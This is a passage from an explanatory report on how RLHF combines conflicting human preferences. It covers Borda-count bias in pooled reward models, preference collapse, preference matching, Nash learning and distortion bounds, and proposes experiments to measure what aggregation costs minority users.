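Divisiveness can also help a poor response. Suppose another option is worth 2 to the people who like the top options and −1.8 to everyone else. Its average utility is 0.1 and its Borda count is 0.5, while an option that everyone values at 0.1 has a Borda count of only 0.2. Pooling votes therefore moves divisive responses toward the middle of the ranking, whether their averages are high or low. Unlike shrinkage, this effect would remain even with unlimited votes.

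Avoiding divisive options can be reasonable. Option 1 gives half the people 2 and the other half nothing, while an option just below 0.8 gives everyone about 0.8. Someone who cares most about the worst-off half would choose the safer option. But the Borda count doesn't measure how much that half loses, so it could rank a divisive option just as low when the losses are small.

### How a 60/40 vote becomes nearly one kind of answer

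These calculations show which response scores highest, but not how often the policy will write it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a vote split 51 to 49. An accurate reward model scores the winning response only slightly higher, but a policy trained only to maximize expected score will write that response every time.

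Methods that don't use scores can have the same problem. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there are two responses, this policy always gives the one the majority prefers, however small the majority. If the vote is close and a few voters change their minds, the policy can switch completely to the other response.

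PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting policy softens this effect. If the two responses start out equally likely, the trained policy writes each with a probability proportional to p^(1/β), where p is the response's share of the vote and β is the weight of the penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore typically raises vote shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often the policy writes the majority's choice.

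| Vote | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β = 0.1, the 40% who prefer the short necklace answer would get it about 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. That finding fits this pattern, but it doesn't show that the votes caused the concentration.

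Researchers disagree about why the policy collapses toward one response. Slocum and colleagues blame the drift penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames maximizing expected reward and argues that the penalty only opposes the collapse. PPO's formula, which multiplies the starting odds by e^(Δ/β), partly supports both explanations. Maximizing the score pushes the policy toward one response. A larger β weakens that push but also pulls the policy toward its starting odds, which may be unrelated to what people want.

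For example, suppose the starting policy writes the short answer nine times as often as the long one, and 60% of voters prefer the long one. The trained policy then writes the long answer 14% of the time with β = 1 and 87% of the time with β = 0.1, neither of which is close to 60%.

The term "preference collapse" can refer to either problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses it for a policy trained without a drift penalty, which always writes the highest-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues use it for a policy that ignores minority preferences because its starting odds were extremely lopsided. They found that such odds were common between pairs of responses Llama-2-7B generated to the same prompt, and suggest that length may be the reason. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so any particular long text is far less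 likely than a short one.

### Making the policy match the vote

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the drift penalty with a reward for diversity. The policy maximizes the average of

r(A) − log π(A)

where π(A) is its probability of writing response A. The average of −log π(A) is called entropy, and it is highest when all responses are equally likely. For two responses with a margin of Δ, let q be the probability of writing the first. The policy maximizes

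qΔ − q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The slope is zero when log[q/(1 − q)] = Δ, so q = σ(Δ). If the reward model has learned a 60/40 vote accurately, the policy writes the long answer 60% of the time, whatever its starting odds were.

The soft preference learning of Slocum and colleagues keeps some influence from the starting policy. It splits the drift penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β for writing things the starting policy was unlikely to write. The trained policy's probabilities are proportional to

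π₀(A)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

When α = β, this is standard training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy that initially wrote the long answer 10% of the time would write it 55% of the time after a 60/40 vote in its favor.

Preference matching is harder to interpret when there are many possible responses. Suppose the long necklace answer has ten equally good wordings and the short answer has one, and 60% of people prefer each long wording to the short one. Preference matching makes each long wording 1.5 times as likely as the short answer, so the policy writes some version of the long answer 94% of the time. The policy's probabilities match the vote on every pair of texts, but they don't match the share of people who want each kind of answer.

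Kim and colleagues want a model to give each response in proportion to the share of people who rank it first. In principle, this avoids the problem with multiple wordings, because people who want a long answer would divide their first choices among the ten versions. Votes on pairs only set limits on these shares. If the medium answer gets 30% of the vote against the long one, at most 30% of people can rank it first. The method estimates which shares are possible and builds a policy from them. Developers can adjust it to give more weight to a response that wins all its head-to-head votes.

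### What the matching experiments measured

The most obvious form of preference matching didn't work well in practice. It rewards diversity, which can lead a policy to write nonsense because most possible strings of words are meaningless. For OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues report a perplexity of 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with standard training. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a language model, and a very high value usually means the text is unnatural.

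They therefore developed a conditional version, which applies the diversity reward only where the starting policy's probability is above a threshold and keeps a drift penalty elsewhere. They trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the policy's relative probabilities for the two with the reward model's predicted vote. A divergence of 0 means a perfect match.

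With β = 1, the best threshold reduced the divergence from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.17 to 0.89 for OPT-1.3B. The paper's larger reported improvement for OPT-1.3B, 41%, comes from β = 0.1. Dividing the reward by 0.1 before matching it makes the target much more lopsided than the reward model's original prediction.

These results show that the policies came to match the reward model more closely, though still far from perfectly. They don't show that the policies wrote each kind of answer as often as people wanted it, because the measure compares individual texts and depends heavily on length.

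The matched policies also changed in ways that nobody had voted for. With the settings that gave Llama-2-7B its best match at β = 1, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that a policy can raise its entropy by writing longer responses, which may explain the increase. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. If those figures are per token, as their size suggests, the entropy of a whole response still rose from about 113 to 200. A policy could therefore get a larger diversity reward by writing longer responses, even if its choice of each token became less varied.

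Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B models. It gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's word choice more random. On grade-school mathematics problems that were hard for the model, it beat standard DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

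Soft preference learning worked best when the policy only partly matched the vote shares. Quality fell as α approached 1, where the match would be exact. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this may be because some votes are mistakes. If one necklace answer is better and 40% of voters misjudged it, a policy that writes the worse answer 40% of the time is copying their errors. Xiao and colleagues likewise want the policy to match the vote shares only for prompts with no single correct answer.

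Even when the votes reflect taste, matching gives users the answer they prefer less often, as does picking a policy at random from an ensemble. Its advantages are that the minority sometimes gets what it wants and people see a wider range of answers. Neither study surveyed users on whether they were more satisfied.

### Do pooled votes make answers bland?

The studies of preference collapse provide little evidence that chatbots hedge because developers have averaged the preferences of people who disagree. They measure whether a policy keeps giving the same kind of answer, which it could do by consistently taking one side of a political question without hedging. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with DPO often used the same name for the doctor in its stories, which is repetitive but not a compromise between groups of readers.

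Pooling could still sometimes favor hedged answers. If people accept moderate departures from their ideals, a compromise can have the highest average utility. Even if they don't, a variance penalty can favor a compromise. In the simulation with options from 0 to 1, a Borda count can also favor an uncontested option over a divisive one with higher average utility. But each result depends on how satisfaction falls with distance from a person's ideal or on which responses are in the dataset.

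The AI judge scored broad answers above clarifying questions, so a policy trained on its scores might learn to cover every possible interpretation. This is only a hint about the effect of pooling human votes, because it was one judge's preference and could exist without any pooling.

Simulated raters can't settle the question either. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters. They are in three equal groups, which prefer concise answers of 20 to 35 words, detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and technical answers of 40 to 60 words. This is useful for studying how a reward model handles conflicting votes, but a 50-word answer could be either a compromise between the first two groups or the right length for the third. The researchers also chose the raters' preferences in advance, so the data can't show how real people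 feel about a compromise.

To find out whether pooling causes hedging, a developer could train one policy on everyone's votes and a separate policy on each group's votes. If only the pooled policy hedged, that would suggest pooling was the cause. If all the policies hedged, individual raters might prefer balanced answers, or the starting model might already have hedged before this training.

### Testing whether people accept a compromise

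If pooling produces compromises, they aren't a problem as long as people are happy with them, but we may not be able to tell that from votes alone. When one group ranks the long answer first, the medium one second and the short one last, and an equally large group ranks them in reverse, the medium answer ties with each of the others. This happens whether people like it almost as much as their favorite or find it nearly useless.

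A better test would have the same people rate all three answers separately. For two equal groups, the compromise has higher average utility than either side's favorite if

average rating of the compromise > (average rating of own side's answer + average rating of other side's answer) / 2

For example, if people rate their own side's answer at 5 and the other side's at 1, the compromise needs an average above 3. Suppose we take each person's rating of the compromise and subtract the average of their other two ratings. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1, then asking 100 people about one prompt would give a standard error of 0.1 for the average difference.

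The test should cover many prompts, because people may accept a medium-length answer about necklaces but reject a partial answer to a medical question. The researchers would need to identify each person's side from separate, earlier judgements, so that random variation in the test ratings doesn't affect who is placed in which group. They should also make the compromises as well written as the other answers, since a badly written one could fail for reasons unrelated to its position.

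Adding two more answers between the extremes would show how satisfaction changes with distance, and whether a squared distance or a bell curve describes it better. Asking whether each answer is acceptable would make the ratings easier to interpret, because a 3 from everyone could mean they are all content or all mildly disappointed. The same people could also rate a response that asks which kind of answer they want, which might serve both groups better than any answer between the extremes.

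## How much is lost by training on pooled votes

Pooled reward models rank responses by Borda count, which can put one response first even when another has higher average utility. Yet developers have trained popular chatbots on pooled votes for years. Pooling may rarely cause serious errors in practice, or the usual tests may be unable to detect them.

### Putting a number on the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user values every response at between 0 and 1 and votes according to

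P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ[u(A) − u(B)])

where u is the value to that user and λ is how consistently people vote for the response they value more. (The paper calls this constant β, but it has nothing to do with the β in PPO.) They use a λ of about 4.6 as an illustration. Someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 would then choose the first 99% of the time.

Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the trained policy would achieve half the average utility of the best policy.

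Some loss is unavoidable when each user casts one anonymous vote. Suppose 18.7% of students value the answer about the Pell Grant at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value the grant answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The grant answer has an average utility of 0.187, and the others have 0.081. But votes between any two answers split evenly, because the minority votes for the grant answer 99% of the time and the majority votes against it 61% of the time. No training method can identify the best answer from these votes. If there are many answers, the policy will almost certainly miss the best one and deliver less than half the average utility it could have.

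The ratio here is 2.3. As the majority's preference gets weaker and the minority gets smaller, it approaches

(λ/2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

which is 2.34 when λ is 4.6, and close to λ/2 when λ is large. More consistent voters make the problem worse, because someone who nearly always votes for the answer they prefer reveals little about how much they prefer it.

### A method that reaches the limit

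Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival would beat in a vote, does as well as this limit allows. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to write responses that people prefer to the other's. If one response beats all the others, the resulting policy always writes it. In the earlier cycle, where long beat medium, medium beat short and short beat long, it writes each a third of the time. In practice, developers approximate this policy by training a model against versions of itself.

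The proof that the method loses so little is short. When λ is 4.6, a user's chance of choosing A over B is never more than

½ + 1.15u(A) − 0.49u(B)

The same limit applies to averages over users and to policies that produce a mix of responses. A policy that gets at least half the votes against the best policy therefore has at least 0.49/1.15, or about 43%, of the best policy's average utility. This bound applies to the Nash policy because it gets at least half the votes against every other policy.

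A pooled reward model doesn't have this guarantee, because the response with the highest Borda count can lose a direct vote to the response with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that when λ is 4.6 and nothing limits how far the policy can drift, standard training has a distortion of more than 2.34 and at most 5.5 (2.34²). For large λ, its distortion is at least about λ, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning.

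These are worst cases, and they depend on where zero is on the scale. In the earlier example of a 70/30 population, the pooled model chose the wrong response. If each user's less preferred response is worth 0, the best response has 1.7 times the average utility of the chosen one. Adding 0.13 to every value leaves the votes and the loss in points unchanged but lowers the ratio to 1.4. Large ratios require responses that are nearly worthless to most people. If everyone values every available response at 0.5 or more, no method can have a ratio above 2.

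With only two responses, Nash learning always picks the majority's choice, so it would make the same mistake of ignoring the minority in the 70/30 population.

### How standard training can fail badly

The losses can be much larger when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. The table shows a small version of the construction Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, again with λ at 4.6.

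| Necklace answer | Value to 95% of users | Value to the other 5% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.059 |
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.066 |

The Borda counts assume that 98% of the responses sampled for comparison are long answers, with 1% each for medium and short ones. Medium and short answers are therefore almost always compared with the long one. The medium answer gets 4.8% of the votes in these comparisons and the short one gets 5.9%, because the small group that wants the short answer votes for it almost every time. The medium answer would beat the short one with 68% of a direct vote, but the two are rarely compared, so the pooled model ranks the short answer higher.

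This does no harm if the policy can write the long answer. But suppose the starting policy writes medium and short answers equally often, almost never writes a long one, and can't drift far enough during training to change that. Training then pushes it toward the short answer, which the majority likes least and which has an average utility of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the medium answer.

The ratio in this construction grows exponentially with λ. If λ is 10 and the majority values the medium answer at 0.1, a minority of 0.02% is enough to reverse the ranking, provided long answers are about 25,000 times as common in the data as either medium or short ones. The medium answer then has 500 times the average utility of the short one. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee, relative to the best policy within the same drift limit, for any starting policy and any way of choosing the pairs.

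Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They note that the LM Arena leaderboard, which fits the same kind of model to votes, deliberately samples new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

In the necklace example, though, the drift penalty alone would suppress the long answer only if its starting probability was below roughly one in a trillion. The reward model scores the long answer about 2.8 points above the short one, so with β = 0.1, PPO would multiply the odds of long over short by e^28, which is more than a trillion. A more realistic obstacle is that PPO learns only from responses the policy writes. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a long answer, it may never write one during training.

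### Whether the data match the starting policy

In reply to this result, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people vote on and the responses the starting policy writes. The paper analyzes standard training with reward clipping, which keeps scores within a fixed range. In the necklace example, a floor two points below the long answer's score would give the medium and short answers equal scores. The policy would then keep writing each of those two answers half the time, for an average utility of 0.12 instead of 0.05.

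They measure the mismatch by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the starting policy. For a representative range of drift penalties, they prove that the distortion is proportional to λB, apart from logarithmic factors. B grows slowly because it is a logarithm. A response a thousand times as common in the data as in the starting policy's output requires a B of at least 6.9, and one a million times as common requires at least 13.8.

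With no mismatch, the distortion of standard training is at most proportional to λ, the same rate as Nash learning. The result doesn't determine the constant factor, so standard training could still lose several times as much as Nash learning in the worst case. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme" in its summary for general readers.

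The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their theorems don't conflict. Gölz and colleagues built their bad case on a mismatch and left open what happens without one. Both papers find that standard training can lose average utility when users disagree, and that a severe mismatch can make the loss much worse. The papers differ in their conclusions about standard training, which Oko and colleagues call "a decent utilitarian aligner".

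That judgement depends on where developers get their data. In the standard procedure, annotators compare responses written by the starting model, so the match should be close at first. But public datasets can contain responses from other models. Those in PRISM came from 21 language models, and a developer who used them to train a different one could have a substantial mismatch.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also describes a proof that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the scores of other responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer has to decide when two responses count as similar.

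Neither distortion paper's guarantee covers every way a real reward model can fail. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and let the model give each response any score, but real models use the same parameters for all responses. The survey by Halpern and colleagues reports a proof that, when scores are linear in a fixed set of features, the model can rank A below B even if every annotator prefers A, because doing so lets it fit the other comparisons better. An aggregation method with a better theoretical guarantee wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

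Worst-case bounds also don't show how often pooling fails. In a simulation by Aouad and colleagues, standard training ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the true average. If most of those pairs were nearly tied, the loss of average utility would be small.

### The defense from voting theory

Voting theorists usually want a voting method to rank first any response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, a property called Condorcet consistency. Borda counts don't guarantee this. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank colors blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore has the highest Borda count, although blue beats both other colors by three votes to two.

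Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that standard training works so well despite violating such a basic requirement because usually only one annotator judges each pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one judgement, the number of comparisons a response won determines its Borda count. A response that won all of them has the highest possible count and gets the top score. If the recorded winners fit a single ranking, the reward model recovers it.

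But under this assumption, each recorded winner is one person's choice. Suppose a member of the five-person group is drawn at random to judge each pair of colors, with a new draw for each pair. Blue wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each color wins once and all three get the same score. The theorem guarantees that the reward model is consistent with the recorded votes, but those votes often won't reflect what most people want.

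The theorem also treats each prompt separately. When a network trains on thousands of similar prompts, single votes have much the same effect as soft labels, so the network still learns the vote splits that the one-annotator assumption removed.

Xiao and colleagues themselves call the success "largely incidental", a result of the cost of hiring more annotators. When several people judge each pair, their paper recommends training on the majority label and counting each pair once. This method, known as the Copeland rule, ranks responses by their number of head-to-head wins. Blue would then come first, and in the necklace example the medium answer would rank above the short one.

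The Copeland rule protects majorities, so it can still lose a lot of average utility when a minority has much stronger preferences.

### Why pair accuracy can't settle the question

Developers often judge a reward model by pair accuracy, the share of held-out pairs where it gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. If the test uses majority labels, a model reaches 100% accuracy by always scoring the majority's choice higher. On a 60/40 pair, it gets the same credit whether it scores that choice 0.41 or 5 points higher. It loses credit if it scores the minority's choice higher because the minority has more at stake.

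Testing against individual votes doesn't fix this. On a pair that splits raters 60/40, a model matches 60% of votes by siding with the majority and only 40% by siding with the minority. If 10% of users want the opposite of everyone else, a model can predict about 90% of votes correctly while getting all of theirs wrong.

Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how much it affects the policy. In the necklace example, the reward model matches the majority on 99.5% of comparisons between different answers. The other 0.5%, which compare medium and short answers, determine what the policy writes. Halpern and colleagues argue more generally in their survey that a reward model matters only through the policy it produces.

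Some alternatives are more informative. Comparing the predicted vote share with the actual share penalizes a model for exaggerating a narrow majority, and reporting accuracy by group shows whose preferences the model predicts poorly. Measuring errors in predicted ratings can reveal improvements that accuracy misses, as it did for PEBS. All these measures require more than one opinion per response, and some also require a record of who gave each opinion.

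### How many raters each response needs

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect a few ratings for each of many responses or many ratings for each of a few responses. The right choice depends on what the ratings are for. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 ratings, using the earlier variances of 0.25 for true quality and 1 for disagreement between raters. It assumes that different people rate each response.

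| Responses × raters | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of one response's average | Chance that a response's raters include nobody from a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 100 × 10 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 10 × 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | almost 0% |

Using one rater per response gives the best estimate of a policy's overall average rating, but no information about disagreement over any particular response. A sample of ten raters will often include no one from a small minority.

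Published recommendations differ in a similar way. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. Its data had only three ratings per item, so it couldn't test large panels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models, based on seven datasets. It found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the results more reproducible than collecting fewer. The two studies used different measures of success, which may explain much of the difference.

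The number of raters needed per item can rise further because the same person usually rates many items, and their habits affect all of those ratings. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for one error measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. On a dataset about toxic language, it rose from 9 to 20. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have at most five raters per item.

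These studies concern evaluation, so they don't imply that every training example needs dozens of raters. A reward model can combine single votes from many similar prompts. A developer could train on cheap data with only a few votes per example and keep a smaller test set, rated by large panels, to check how the model treats minorities.

### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would measure how satisfied real users are with policies that differ only in how training combined people's judgements. Developers would have one group of annotators both vote on responses and rate them, then train separate policies from the same starting model using pooled votes, majority labels, Nash learning and average ratings. The policies should all end up equally far from the starting model, since otherwise a difference in satisfaction might just be due to stronger training.

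The experiment should also vary whether the starting model or other models write the responses. If pooled votes did about as well as the alternatives when the starting model wrote them, but much worse when other models did, that would support Oko and colleagues' explanation. If pooling did worse in both cases, the mismatch couldn't be the whole problem.

A varied group of new users would then rate the policies' responses to their own prompts, without knowing which policy produced each response. Suppose the random variation in ratings had a standard deviation of 23.5 points out of 100, as Raj estimated for PRISM. If 450 people each rated two policies on five prompts, the difference between the policies' averages would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, assuming the errors were independent, which is small enough to detect a difference of 2 points. For a group that made up 10% of the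 sample, the standard error would be 2.2 points, so the researchers would need to recruit extra people from any minority they wanted to study.

Experiments with real users are practical for the related question of personalized fine-tuning. *PRISM-X* (2026), cited in Halpern and colleagues' survey, studies it with both human and simulated users. A comparison of aggregation rules could also use both, with simulated users to find prompts where the rules produce different policies and real people to judge the results.
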